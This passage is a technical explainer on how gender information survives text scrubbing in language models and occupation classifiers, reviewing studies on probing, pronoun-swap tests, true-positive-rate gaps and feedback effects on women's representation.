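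"Air" had one of the larger coefficients for men in the obituaries. To find out why, Saran and George extracted the ten words on either side of every "air" and counted the phrases it appeared in. Military phrases such as "air force", "air corps" and "air base" accounted for 1,174 of the 1,847 uses in men's obituaries, or 64%, but only 21 of the 214 uses in women's, or 10%.

The military phrases are about 12 times as common in men's obituaries as in women's, while "fresh air", "on the air", "open air" and "air pollution" are almost three times as common in women's. These figures adjust for the collection having about 4.6 obituaries of men for every obituary of a woman. The report compares raw counts instead, which gives men-to-women ratios of 56 to 1 for the military phrases and 1.6 to 1 for the others, and it describes the second group as much more balanced. A phrase equally common for both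 would have a raw ratio of 4.6 to 1.

"Air" therefore combines a strong cue for men with a weaker one for women. A bag-of-words model that uses only single words has to give both cues the same coefficient, while BERT also uses the surrounding words and can separate them. Deleting "air" everywhere would remove both cues and make some sentences unreadable. Saran and George recommend deleting only the military phrases. This would still remove much of the subject of an air force pilot's obituary, and they acknowledge that it removes real history.

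They find the same pattern for "world", but overstate it. They report that references to the world wars make up 56% of its uses in men's obituaries, a figure that adds the counts for "world war", "world war i" and "world war ii". The first phrase is part of the other two, so the total probably counts most references twice. Counting each reference once lowers the share to 28.5%. After the same adjustment, references to the world wars are still about ten times as common in men's obituaries as in women's.

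### The reasons LLaMA-2 gave

LLaMA-2 also explained its guesses. Saran and George used a program to sort 1,200 of these explanations into six groups by similar wording, then named the groups.

| Kind of reason | Share of explanations | What LLaMA-2 pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational stereotypes | 28% | A farmer who later became a senator |
| Leftover names | 21% | The surname Saldivar |
| Time and place | 19% | An era and location that suggested a gender |
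| Pronouns | 12% | "They", which it took to mean a man |
| Family and relationships | 11% | Phrases such as "first marriage" |
| Institutions | 9% | Institutions dominated by men |

In the pronoun group, the neutral replacement "they" was meant to hide gender but failed to. Some of the other reasons are statistically accurate. LLaMA-2 inferred that a player in the Russian second division was a man because women's football is less common there, which Saran and George accept is true. Models learn such facts in pretraining, so scrubbing the text does not remove them.

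These reasons may not be the ones that produced the guesses. A language model writes explanations by predicting plausible words, so an explanation need not match the calculation behind the answer. LLaMA-2 could have guessed "male" because most people in such texts are men, and then named the farming career because it sounds like a reason. Saran and George don't report testing this by deleting the detail that LLaMA-2 cites and checking whether its guess changes. There is some independent evidence that leftover names give gender away, because LLaMA-2's accuracy on WikiBios fell by more than 12 points between the first step and the last, which removes most names. But the last step also removes gendered nouns, so names may account for only part of the fall.

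## What does BERT store about gender, and does training on scrubbed text remove it?

BERT stores strong associations between occupations and pronouns, which it learns in pretraining, before a developer scrubs any text. After fine-tuning on scrubbed biographies, gender is harder to extract from a model's representations, but a probe can still find it, and the model's decisions about men and women change much less. It is unclear how much of the reduction comes from a change in the model, because the text used to test it may also have lacked pronouns.

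Encoded bias consists of gender associations in a model's internal representations, while expressed bias appears in its outputs. A developer can reduce either one without changing the other much.

### Filling in the pronoun beside an occupation

Pretraining teaches BERT roughly how much more common one pronoun is than the other beside an occupation. For each hidden word, training reduces a loss, −log₂ P(original word). Suppose "he" fills the blank in 80% of sentences like "___ is a surgeon", and "she" in 20%. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 50% has an average loss of 1 bit, while one that gives "he" 80% and "she" 20% has an average loss of 0.72 bits, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes BERT towards the 80:20 split in the text, even if the true share of women among surgeons is different.

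Researchers can measure the result by hiding the pronoun and comparing the probabilities that BERT gives to "he" and "she". Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the difference:

Pronoun bias = P(he) − P(she)

A model that had learned the 80:20 split would score 0.6 for "surgeon". The smaller version of BERT also gives "surgeon" a positive score, which means it leans male. It scores 0.81 for "prosecutor" and 0.74 for "lawyer", but −0.57 for "receptionist" and −0.73 for "nurse". Across 303 occupations, the average absolute score is 0.44, which would be a split of 72% to 28% if the two pronouns took up all the probability.

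Fatemi and colleagues tested two ways to reduce this bias. Both use Wikipedia sentences that mention stereotyped occupations, each paired with a copy in which the gendered words are swapped. The first method continues BERT's pretraining on these pairs and updates all its parameters, which lowered the average bias score to 0.16. The second method, GEEP, freezes BERT and gives each occupation name a new list of 768 numbers, which starts out random and is trained only on the pairs. This lowered the score to 0.13. RoBERTa's average score on eight language tasks fell from 86.5 to 80.2 with the first method and to 83.3 with GEEP, but BERT's fell by less than one point with either.

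GEEP changes only how BERT represents the names of occupations, so these scores don't show that it removed gender information from the model. In Bias in Bios, the classifier never receives the sentence that names the occupation, so the text it receives from a surgeon's biography may be a list of operations and hospitals. BERT would process those words with its original parameters, including any that associate surgery with men.

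### Separating the job from a general preference for "he"

A model might favour "he" beside "surgeon" merely because it favours "he" in most sentences. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, correct for this by running each sentence twice. They first hide only the word for the person, as in "___ is a kindergarten teacher", and record the probability of "he". They then hide the occupation as well and record it again. The association is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

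Association = ln [P(he | occupation visible) ÷ P(he | occupation hidden)]

If "he" has a probability of 60% with the occupation hidden and 30% with it visible, the association is ln 0.5, or −0.69. A negative value means naming the occupation makes "he" less likely.

Bartl and colleagues applied this to 60 occupations chosen from US workforce statistics and 18 words or phrases for people, such as "he" and "my mother". The table converts their average associations back into ratios, so 0.44 means that naming the occupation cut a word's probability to 44% of its earlier value.

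| Occupations | Effect on words for women | Effect on words for men |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all workers are men | × 0.44 | × 1.17 |
| About half are women | × 0.70 | × 1.05 |
| Almost all workers are women | × 1.65 | × 0.51 |

The first and last rows follow the real workforce, but in the middle row, where women hold about half the jobs, naming the occupation still made words for women less likely. Bartl and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes stereotypes as well as facts about employment. But BERT learned from text, and writers may mention men in these jobs more often than women. The correction also fails in German, where the noun for an occupation usually has a masculine or feminine form that indicates the person's gender.

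These associations are fairly easy to shift, at least as measured by masked-word tests. When Bartl and colleagues trained BERT further on fewer than 5,000 short Wikipedia passages with the genders swapped, the ratio for women in male-dominated occupations rose from 0.44 to 1.14. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* reports a similar change with a measure based on the ratio of P(he) to P(she). For a typical occupation, the smaller BERT gave one pronoun about 2.4 times the probability of the other. After further training on gender-balanced news sentences, the ratio was about 1.06. But the researchers selected those sentences because they contained one of the 60 occupations in the test, so the result is weak evidence about clues such as "army" or "breast cancer".

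### Preferences in sentences with no gendered associations

Models can also prefer one pronoun when no word in the sentence points to a gender. Belém, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested 28 language models on such sentences in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* The models were text generators such as Llama 2 and Pythia, and did not include BERT.

The researchers first counted which words appear near "he" and "she" in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Their score for a word w amounts to

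δ(w) = log [P(w | near "she") ÷ P(w | near "he")]

A score near zero means the word appears about as often near one pronoun as near the other, after allowing for how common each pronoun is. They picked 500 words with scores near zero, had ChatGPT write sentences around them, and discarded sentences that contained a strongly gendered word. They also filtered two existing sets of sentences about occupations in the same way. Each sentence had a "he" version and a "she" version, and a model passed if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models passed on 9% to 41% of the sentences. For "We appreciate that he's here" and its counterpart with "she", 22 of the 28 models gave the "he" version a higher probability.

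Belém and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the statistics of its training text should have no preference between "he" and "she" when every word in a sentence is neutral by their measure. But the best guess for such a sentence is the overall ratio of "he" to "she" in the training text. If "he" is more than 1.65 times as common, a model that had learned the text perfectly would fail the test on every such sentence.

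But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models favoured different genders. On the shortest ChatGPT sentences, MPT-30B favoured "she" more often than "he" by 58 percentage points, while Mixtral favoured "he" more often by 52 points. On the occupation sentences, the larger models in the comparison all favoured "he", even after the filtering. Belém and colleagues looked for patterns that might explain the preferences and found none.

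A preference for one pronoun is also different from leakage. Masked-pronoun tests use sentences about nobody in particular, so there is no true gender to recover. To measure leakage, researchers need texts about real people and a probe.

### Why "she" keeps its meaning when training never uses it

The recurrent network in the Bias in Bios study shows how gender information from pretraining can survive training on scrubbed text. As the previous section described, "she" never appeared in the network's training biographies, yet the network gave the word a great deal of attention when it appeared in a test biography. The way the network computes attention makes this possible.

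The network of De-Arteaga and colleagues first replaces each word with its fastText vector, which is a list of numbers. The fastText developers had trained these vectors on another part of Common Crawl with all the pronouns in place. A recurrent layer combines each vector with its neighbours, and a small formula turns the result into an attention weight. The formula works on any list of numbers, so it also produces a weight for a word that never appeared in the network's training data.

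Words used in similar contexts have similar vectors, so the vector for "she" is probably close to those for words such as "woman" and "mother". Scrubbing leaves those two words in the training biographies, and the network learns to give them weight. It can then also give a high weight to any word with a similar vector, including "she". Because scrubbing removes "she" from the training text, training cannot change its vector or teach the network to ignore it.

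BERT and RoBERTa have more opportunity to retain gender in this way, because pretraining sets the parameters of every layer as well as the word vectors. Fine-tuning on scrubbed text can change those layers, but the text contains no examples that would teach the models to ignore a pronoun. Researchers have to measure whether the models ignore pronouns anyway.

### Measuring gender in bits

Orgad and colleagues measured stored gender information with minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020. An ordinary probe is scored on its accuracy after training on all its data. Minimum description length probing also accounts for how many examples the probe needs, so it distinguishes information that is easy to extract from information that is hard to extract.

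The method treats probing as a problem of sending a message. Two people both have the model's representations of N biographies, but only the sender knows each subject's gender. Without a probe, the sender needs log₂ C bits per person, where C is the number of categories. For two genders, that is one bit each. With a probe, the sender can do better:

1. The sender transmits the genders for a small first block of n₁ people at the full price of one bit each.
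2. Both sides train the same probe on that block.
3. The sender encodes the next block using the probe's predictions. Each person costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct gender.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process until the data run out.

The total length and the resulting compression are

L(online) = n₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ p(correct gender), summed over everyone after the first block

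Compression = N log₂ C ÷ L(online)

With 1,000 people, a first block of 20 takes 20 bits. If the probe then gives the correct gender a probability of 90% every time, each of the other 980 people takes 0.15 bits, for a total of 149. The message shrinks from 1,000 bits to 169, a compression of 5.9. If the probe needed hundreds of examples to become that good, the early blocks would take more bits and compression would be lower. Memorising earlier people doesn't help, because the sender always uses the probe on people it has not yet been trained on. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the message, since the probe must have given the correct gender a probability of 50% or less.

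Orgad and colleagues used a first block of 2% of the data, so the highest compression they could obtain was 50.

### Four versions of one occupation classifier

The experiment compares four ways to prepare the training biographies from Bias in Bios. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupation from each of these:

- the original biographies;
- an oversampled set, which repeats biographies of the rarer gender in each occupation until the numbers are equal;
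- a subsampled set, which discards biographies of the more common gender until the numbers are equal;
- scrubbed biographies, with the original numbers of men and women.

They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. They then froze each model, probed its representation of each test biography for gender, and measured the TPR gap for every occupation. Every test set had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

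Finally, they froze each fine-tuned RoBERTa and trained a new final classification layer on the original biographies to replace the old one. The new layer could learn to use gender information if the old layer had simply not used it, but there should be little for it to use if the earlier training had removed gender from the representations.

The table gives averages over the seeds. The correlation is between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women, and a high value means the classifier recognises women best in the jobs where they are most common. Orgad and colleagues report the total size of the gaps across the 28 occupations, and the table shows the average per occupation in percentage points.

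| Training biographies | Compression of gender | Occupation accuracy | Correlation, before → after retraining | Average gap, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 86.1% | 0.76 → 0.78 | 8.5 → 8.9 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 85.2% | 0.73 → 0.81 | 7.7 → 9.3 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 86.1% | 0.32 → 0.70 | 5.7 → 7.7 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 85.1% | 0.70 → 0.71 | 7.2 → 7.1 |

Before any fine-tuning, the pretrained RoBERTa had a compression of 10.12. Fine-tuning it to predict occupations from the original biographies, with all the pronouns present, lowered this to 4.12. Gender therefore became less than half as extractable, presumably because information that distinguishes occupations displaced some of the gender information in the final representation. A RoBERTa with random parameters scored 5.61, higher than the fine-tuned model. Even a random network's output depends on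 which words it received, so a probe can learn to detect pronouns from it.

Scrubbing reduced the extractability of gender far more than the other methods did, but it had a modest effect on decisions. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and the average TPR gap shrank by about a sixth. The total difference in precision between men and women fell by 28%, where precision is the share of people labelled as, say, surgeons who are surgeons. Subsampling cut that difference by 57% and the average TPR gap by a third, but barely changed compression.

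Orgad and colleagues explain the contrast by what the classifier can learn from the data. In the subsampled set, every occupation has as many women as men, so gender doesn't help predict occupation and training doesn't push the final layer to give it weight. Scrubbing leaves the gender imbalance within occupations in place. A word such as "husband" is still correlated with both women and nursing, and the classifier can use that correlation to predict occupation.

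Subsampling mostly affected the final layer. When the researchers retrained that layer on the original biographies, the correlation rose back from 0.32 to 0.70. They confirmed this by training only a final layer on top of a frozen, pretrained RoBERTa. The correlation was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with the subsampled ones, although the representations were identical. With scrubbed biographies, it was 0.81.

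Orgad and colleagues call the effect of subsampling superficial. This is true if someone later reuses the model for another task, because the model still contains gender information that it could use there. But a company that deploys the subsampled classifier as it is would still get smaller gaps than one that deploys the scrubbed classifier.

They also note that the scrubbed model regained the least bias after retraining, and infer that RoBERTa itself had absorbed the effect of scrubbing. The average gap gives some support for this, since it stayed at 7.1 points, compared with 8.9 for the model fine-tuned on original biographies. But scrubbing had removed little bias, so there was little to regain.

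More generally, the extractability of gender was a poor guide to a model's decisions. Across all the fine-tuned models, differences in compression accounted for less than 5% of the variation in either measure of the TPR gap. After retraining, they accounted for 30% of the variation in the correlation and 45% in the total gap. Extractability is therefore a better guide to what a new classifier could learn from a model than to what the existing classifier does.

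### Was the probed text scrubbed too?

The fall in compression from 4.12 to 1.70 has two possible explanations, depending on which biographies the researchers used to probe the scrubbed model. If those biographies were scrubbed as well, the probe had no pronouns to detect, and compression would have fallen even if RoBERTa had not changed. If they still had their pronouns, RoBERTa must have learned to pass on less information about them.

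Orgad and colleagues don't state whether the probing data was scrubbed, describing it only as the test set. An appendix suggests that it was, because it reports that a probe identified gender with 68.8% accuracy after scrubbing, compared with 90.7% on "the original, non-scrubbed data". With men and women balanced in every occupation, 68.8% is almost the same as the 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network reached on scrubbed text.

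However, the accuracy and the compression don't fit together well. A probe that is wrong about 31.2% of people compresses best if it predicts 37.6% of them correctly with certainty and guesses at random for the remaining 62.4%, at one bit each. That averages 0.624 bits per person, a compression of 1.60. A real probe's predictions are rarely all either certain or random, so it would usually compress much less, yet the reported figure is 1.70. The two numbers probably come from different measurements, and perhaps from different versions of the text.

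The experiment with the frozen RoBERTa also suggests that some tests used biographies with pronouns. Training the final layer on scrubbed text made some kinds of bias worse. For example, the total difference between men and women in false positive rates (how often the classifier assigns people to an occupation they don't have) grew by 29%. This increase is easier to explain if the test text contained pronouns, which the layer would not have learned to handle from scrubbed text.

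This uncertainty also affects the TPR gaps. If the test biographies kept their pronouns, the correlation of 0.70 describes a system trained on scrubbed text and then used on ordinary text. But another experiment also found that scrubbing has a modest effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the gender indicators from all the text their classifiers received, and the correlation for their recurrent network fell only from 0.82 to 0.74.

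Orgad and colleagues show that gender can still be extracted from a model fine-tuned on scrubbed text, but not how much of it the training removed, because they report only one result for each model. Probing both fine-tuned models on the same biographies, with and without pronouns, would settle the question.

In the appendix, Orgad and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict gender from scrubbed biographies, deleted its most useful words and repeated the process. Among nurses, "midwife" still indicated women, and "emergency" and "forces" indicated men, which suggests differences in specialty. "Husband" was the strongest sign of a woman, even though the researchers give it as an example of a word that scrubbing removes.

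### Where gender sits in the layers

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used the same kind of probe on every layer of several models, including both sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and a newer model called JINA Embeddings. In all of these models, gender first became harder to extract from one layer to the next, and near the end it was harder to extract than from a randomly initialised model. It then became much easier to extract, and the final layer had the highest compression of any layer, at about 23 for both sizes of BERT. (The paper prints the compression ratio with the numerator and denominator swapped, but its values fit the definition given above.)

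Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a model as biased if gender is clearly easier to extract from it than from a random network. Under that definition, a model counts as biased even if it only encodes which pronoun was in the text. They don't mention scrubbing the biographies, and their results imply that explicit gender indicators were present. A compression of 23 means that encoding gender takes 0.043 bits per person. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit, so the probe was wrong about at most 4.3% of people. Jourdan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict gender, and on scrubbed text it was still wrong about 10% of people. Much of what Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured is therefore probably BERT's encoding of "he" or "she" in the text, which it needs to predict other words in a sentence.

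Their comparisons between versions of a model are more informative, because each version read the same text. Fine-tuning on occupations made gender much harder to extract from all three models they tested, often harder than from a random network. This agrees with the fall from 10.12 to 4.12 that Orgad and colleagues found. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar therefore suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the final classification layer. The frozen RoBERTa experiment, in which only that layer changed, supports this.

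They also tested methods that change the gendered words in training text, as Fatemi and colleagues did. Compression in the final layer was 23.08 for the original larger BERT, 11.98 for a version given such text throughout pretraining, and 20.34 for a version given it only in an extra round of training at the end. Each altered model did better than the original on at least two of three standard tests of bias in outputs, so a model can score well on such tests while gender remains nearly as easy to extract as before. The same could be true of Fatemi and colleagues' model, despite the drop from 0.44 to 0.16 in their pronoun test.

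### Training on text with neutral pronouns

A developer could instead remove gendered pronouns from the text BERT is trained on. Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, tried a limited version of this with 379,000 abstracts of medical papers from 1965 to 1980. They used a large language model, Llama 3.1, to find pronouns that referred to someone identified only by occupation, such as "the surgeon", and changed them to forms of "they". They left pronouns for patients and named people unchanged. The procedure altered 1,400 abstracts, less than 0.4% of the total.

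Schaefer and Roberts then continued training BERT on the edited collection to produce a model called MOBERT, and trained a second copy on the unedited collection for comparison. They tested both on 50 later sentences about physicians, surgeons, doctors, practitioners and nurses. Each model had to fill in a hidden pronoun with a form of "he", "she" or "they".

| Model | Sentences completed with a form of "they" |
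|---|---|
| BERT trained further on the unedited abstracts | 4% |
| PubMedBERT, trained on medical abstracts from all periods | 20% |
| BERT without further training | 40% |
| MOBERT | 70% |

The first and last rows differ only in the 1,400 edited abstracts, so a small number of edits can greatly change which pronoun BERT predicts. The effect varied by occupation, with MOBERT choosing "they" in all ten sentences about surgeons but in only three of the ten about nurses. Schaefer and Roberts point out that "nurse" was the rarest of the five terms in the edited abstracts. It is also the term most strongly associated with women, and five occupations are too few to separate the two explanations.

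The test counts only the top choice, so it can miss a remaining association. If MOBERT gave "they" a probability of 60%, "he" 35% and "she" 5%, the sentence would count as neutral, although "he" would still be seven times as likely as "she". MOBERT also began as an ordinary BERT already trained on books and Wikipedia, and the edited abstracts still contained gendered pronouns for patients and named people. Schaefer and Roberts did not probe MOBERT's representations or test whether it could identify a person's gender from scrubbed text, so it is unknown whether it leaks less gender information than BERT.

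## Does the remaining gender information change a classifier's decisions?

Classifiers trained on scrubbed biographies still recognise men and women in the same occupation at different rates, and they tend to recognise women least reliably in the occupations where women are rarest. The remaining words therefore affect decisions. It is harder to establish how much of the effect comes from gender itself, because those words also reflect people's specialties and careers.

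### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A successful probe doesn't prove that a classifier uses gender. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates why with a tiny network that receives three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output layer multiplies these values by 0, 1 and 0, so the output is i + j + k. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first value, but changing that value would not affect the output. In the same way, an occupation classifier could compute a number that records gender and give it a weight of zero in every occupation's score.

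Results from real classifiers also suggest that the presence of gender information is a poor predictor of whether a classifier uses it. In the RoBERTa experiments by Orgad and colleagues, how easily gender could be extracted barely predicted the gaps in true positive rate (TPR). *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) cites a study by Shen and colleagues that found no correlation between leakage from a model's representations and differences in outcomes.

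To test whether a classifier uses the remaining gender information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the classifier's decisions change. One approach is ablation, which erases a property from the model's representations and then measures the model's behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses ablation to study a property's influence on behaviour rather than how easily a probe can extract the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this test assumes the erasure removes only the chosen property. If erasing gender also damaged information about medicine, a classifier that identifies surgeons could change its predictions even if it had never used gender.

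An ablation that doesn't change a classifier's decisions is also hard to interpret, because it may not have removed all the information it targeted. In experiments on a different language task, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) erased information about the correct answer, and the classifier's accuracy did not fall. A classifier uses that information, so the erasure must have missed some of it. The paper suggests that the representations held the same information in several places.

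Two other tests do not alter the model's internals. A researcher can swap the gender indicators in a text and check whether the prediction changes, which isolates the effect of pronouns and titles. A researcher can also compare how often the classifier correctly identifies the same job for men and for women, which captures the combined effect of everything in the text.

### Swapping the pronouns

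De-Arteaga and colleagues ran the swap test on three classifiers trained on unscrubbed biographies: the bag of words and the recurrent network described earlier, and one that averaged the fastText vectors of all the words in a biography. They deleted the first names from 99,335 test biographies and swapped the other gender indicators, such as "he" for "she". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with the averaged vectors and 4.6% with the recurrent network.

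These classifiers use explicit gender indicators, although some of the changes may come from deleting the names. The bag-of-words classifier identified some people's occupations correctly only after the swap, and many of its original mistakes about them fit stereotypes. In this group, it had first labelled 14.7% of the female rappers as models and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys. It had labelled 4.8% of the female surgeons as professors and 3.8% as physicians.

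The swap test shows what a classifier would predict if a biography used different pronouns. As De-Arteaga and colleagues note, it can't show what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender, because that person might have had a different specialty or written about it differently.

A classifier that reads only scrubbed text automatically passes a pronoun-swapping test because no pronouns remain to swap, but passing doesn't guarantee that it treats men and women equally. Chen and colleagues set a bag-of-words classifier's weights for pronouns and titles to zero. Swapping those words then had no effect in any occupation, but the classifier still recognised men and women at different rates in most of them. The word list doesn't include first names, so names may explain part of the remaining difference.

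The same team fine-tuned BERT on Bias in Bios in several ways and measured two gaps for each occupation. The swap gap is the difference in TPR between the same biographies with female pronouns and with male pronouns. The observed gap is the difference in TPR between women's and men's biographies. The table gives the root mean square of each gap across occupations, which counts large gaps more heavily.

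| How the researchers trained BERT | Swap gap (points) | Observed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 1.46 | 7.47 |
| Originals plus copies with swapped pronouns and titles | 0.14 | 6.49 |
| Originals, reweighted to balance gender within occupations | 0.38 | 4.63 |
| Reweighted originals plus swapped copies | 0.15 | 4.60 |

Adding swapped copies trains BERT not to rely on pronouns to predict occupation, and it cut the swap gap by 90%. The observed gap fell by only 13%, about as much as it varies between training runs. Reweighting reduced the observed gap by much more, because it also weakens the link between occupation and other gendered words, such as "husband". Overall accuracy stayed between 95.5% and 95.8% in all four cases.

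### TPR gaps before and after scrubbing

De-Arteaga and colleagues report that scrubbing narrowed the true positive rate (TPR) gaps and left accuracy roughly the same. They summarise the pattern across occupations by correlating each occupation's gap with its share of women.

| Classifier | Correlation with indicators | Correlation after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
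| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation in one quantity that another accounts for. The percentage of women in an occupation accounted for 67% to 74% of the variation in the gaps with the gender indicators present, and 50% to 55% after scrubbing.

A correlation doesn't measure how large the gaps are. If scrubbing halved every gap, the correlation would not change. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) therefore reports the sum of the gaps as a separate measure. De-Arteaga and colleagues show the size of each gap only in plots, including the scrubbed gap for surgeons in their appendix, but they say that the gap remains very large for some occupations.

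Neutralising gendered words can narrow a classifier's gender gap in one occupation and widen it in another. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on biographies in which every first name was "Camille" and all the pronouns and titles were of one gender. This narrowed the gap against female surgeons but widened the gap in favour of female physicians, whom models trained on the original text already recognised more often than male physicians.

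Removing the indicators led DistilBERT to label more women as surgeons and as physicians. Some of the added labels were correct, which raised the TPR for women, but others were wrong, which lowered the precision for women (the share of these labels that were correct). Measured by precision, the models became less favourable to women in both occupations. A developer could therefore report that the edit reduced bias against female surgeons if they used TPR, or increased it if they used precision.

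Gaps for rare groups are also unstable. Jourdan and colleagues trained 50 models at each of four sample sizes, and with the smaller samples the surgeon gap sometimes favoured women and sometimes men. A sample of 10,000 biographies contains 51 female surgeons, and about 15 of them are in the 30% kept for testing. Correctly classifying one more of them raises their TPR by almost seven points. A company that tests its classifier on a few thousand of its applicants would have the same problem.

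Newer models have gaps too. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 to name the occupation in a reduced version of Bias in Bios. The overall true positive rates for men and women differed by only 6 points, but the root mean square gap across occupations was 28.5 points. The overall difference can be small even when many occupations have large gaps, because gaps in opposite directions offset each other. The reduced dataset may exaggerate the root mean square gap because it includes few people from rare occupations.

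### Using gender without producing a gap

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their recurrent network gave attention to the word "women" in occupations with little or no gap. They conclude that a classifier can use gender information without treating men and women unequally on average. This can happen if gender clues help the classifier recognise some women but cause it to misclassify others, or if two clues have opposite effects.

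Pastors are an example of the second case. Chen and colleagues list seven occupations for which the swap gap and the observed gap have opposite signs, and the table below shows three of them. A positive number means that women, or biographies with female pronouns, have the higher TPR. The last column assumes that the effects of the pronouns and the other words add up.

| Occupation | Observed gap (points) | Swap gap (points) | Implied effect of the other words (points) |
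|---|---|---|---|
| Pastor | +1.3 | −8.8 | +10.1 |
| Physician | +10.5 | −0.5 | +11.0 |
| DJ | −11.5 | +0.8 | −12.3 |

The observed gap between male and female pastors is small because two effects offset each other, so it doesn't show how much the pronouns matter. Female pronouns make the classifier considerably less likely to recognise a pastor, and something else in women's biographies makes up for this. If these effects are additive, deleting the pronouns would create a gap of about 10 points in favour of female pastors and leave female DJs slightly worse off. It would also slightly widen the gap in favour of female physicians, the same direction of change that Jourdan and colleagues found with DistilBERT.

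A gap can also appear without the classifier inferring gender. Suppose female surgeons more often work in a specialty whose vocabulary resembles that of general medicine. A classifier that looks only for surgical terms would miss a larger share of female surgeons than male ones, even if it didn't represent gender at all. A gap on scrubbed text therefore doesn't show whether the classifier inferred gender. A female surgeon whom a recruiter never finds is affected the same way in both cases, but the remedy may differ, because erasing gender from the model would do little about a gap caused by specialty.

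### How a gap makes a minority smaller

A TPR gap can change the gender mix of the people a classifier selects. Given unscrubbed text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons with the same mix as the test data, 146 women and 854 men, it would recognise about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. The share of women would fall from 14.6% of all the surgeons to 11.6% of those recognised.

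De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the under-represented gender has the lower TPR. Let π be the share of women among surgeons, and let T_w and T_m be the TPRs for women and men. By Bayes' rule, the share of women among correctly recognised surgeons is

P(woman | surgeon, recognised) = πT_w ÷ [πT_w + (1 − π)T_m]

Dividing this by the corresponding share for men gives the ratio of women to men among the recognised surgeons:

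women : men = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [T_w ÷ T_m]

The first factor is the original ratio of women to men. If T_w is smaller than T_m, the second factor is below 1 and the ratio falls. For the surgeons, 0.171 × 0.768 = 0.131, which corresponds to 11.6% women.

The proof does not depend on the cause of the gap, so it also applies to a classifier that reads scrubbed text. If scrubbing halved the surgeon gap by raising the women's rate to 62.75%, women's share would still fall from 14.6% to 13.1%.

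The effect grows if the people selected in one round form the pool for the next. If the surgeon rates stay constant, each round multiplies the ratio of women to men by 0.768. Women would make up 4.4% of the pool after five rounds and 1.2% after ten.

De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds with the gaps of their recurrent network, apparently on scrubbed text. They did not hold the gap constant. They fitted a straight line to the gaps of the 28 occupations, which predicts a gap from the current share of women:

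Gap(t) = β₀ + β₁π(t)

The share in the next round is then

π(t+1) = π(t)T_w ÷ {π(t)T_w + [1 − π(t)][T_w − Gap(t)]}

(The paper prints a plus sign before the gap, but it should be a minus under the paper's definition.) Because β₁ is positive, the gap against women widens as their share falls, so each round reduces the ratio of women to men by a larger factor than the last. The size of each reduction also depends on the TPRs themselves. A gap of −20 points could mean 60% for women and 80% for men, or 70% and 90%, and women's share falls faster in the first case. The researchers therefore plot a range of outcomes for each starting share.

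The simulation shows how the mechanism works but is a poor forecast for any real profession. It has no new entrants, and it removes everyone the classifier misses, although a surgeon whom a recruiter overlooks stays in the profession. It also assumes that differences between occupations at one point in time predict how a single occupation would change.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested a different feedback loop by retraining a model on its own output. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios. They then had the model generate new biographies, retrained it on them, and repeated the process five times. After each round, they showed it real biographies and had it choose between the correct occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician.

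The summary score for the TPR gaps was 10.3 before any of this training and 13.2 after training on the human biographies. When the model continued the opening words of real biographies, the score rose to 20.4 in the fourth round and was 19.4 in the fifth. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score peaked at 18.8 in the second round, then fell to 13.5. But the model was also getting worse at the task as a whole, so the lower score was not an improvement. Its accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell to about the level of guessing. Repeated rounds can therefore increase the gaps, but not steadily.

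### Women whose biographies read like men's

TPR gaps compare women as a group with men as a group, so they can't show whether a classifier favours some women over others. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng et al., 2021) examines whether a classifier for a male-dominated occupation gives higher scores to women whose biographies resemble men's.

The researchers first trained a norm scorer, a logistic regression that estimates from a scrubbed biography the probability that its subject uses "she". They weighted the training data so that men and women counted equally within each occupation, which stops the scorer from just learning which jobs women do. It predicted gender correctly 68% of the time. A low score for a woman means that her biography resembles those of men in the data. To check that the scorer had learned something people would recognise as gendered, the researchers compared its word weights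 with ratings that US undergraduates had given to 600 words, and found a correlation of 0.68.

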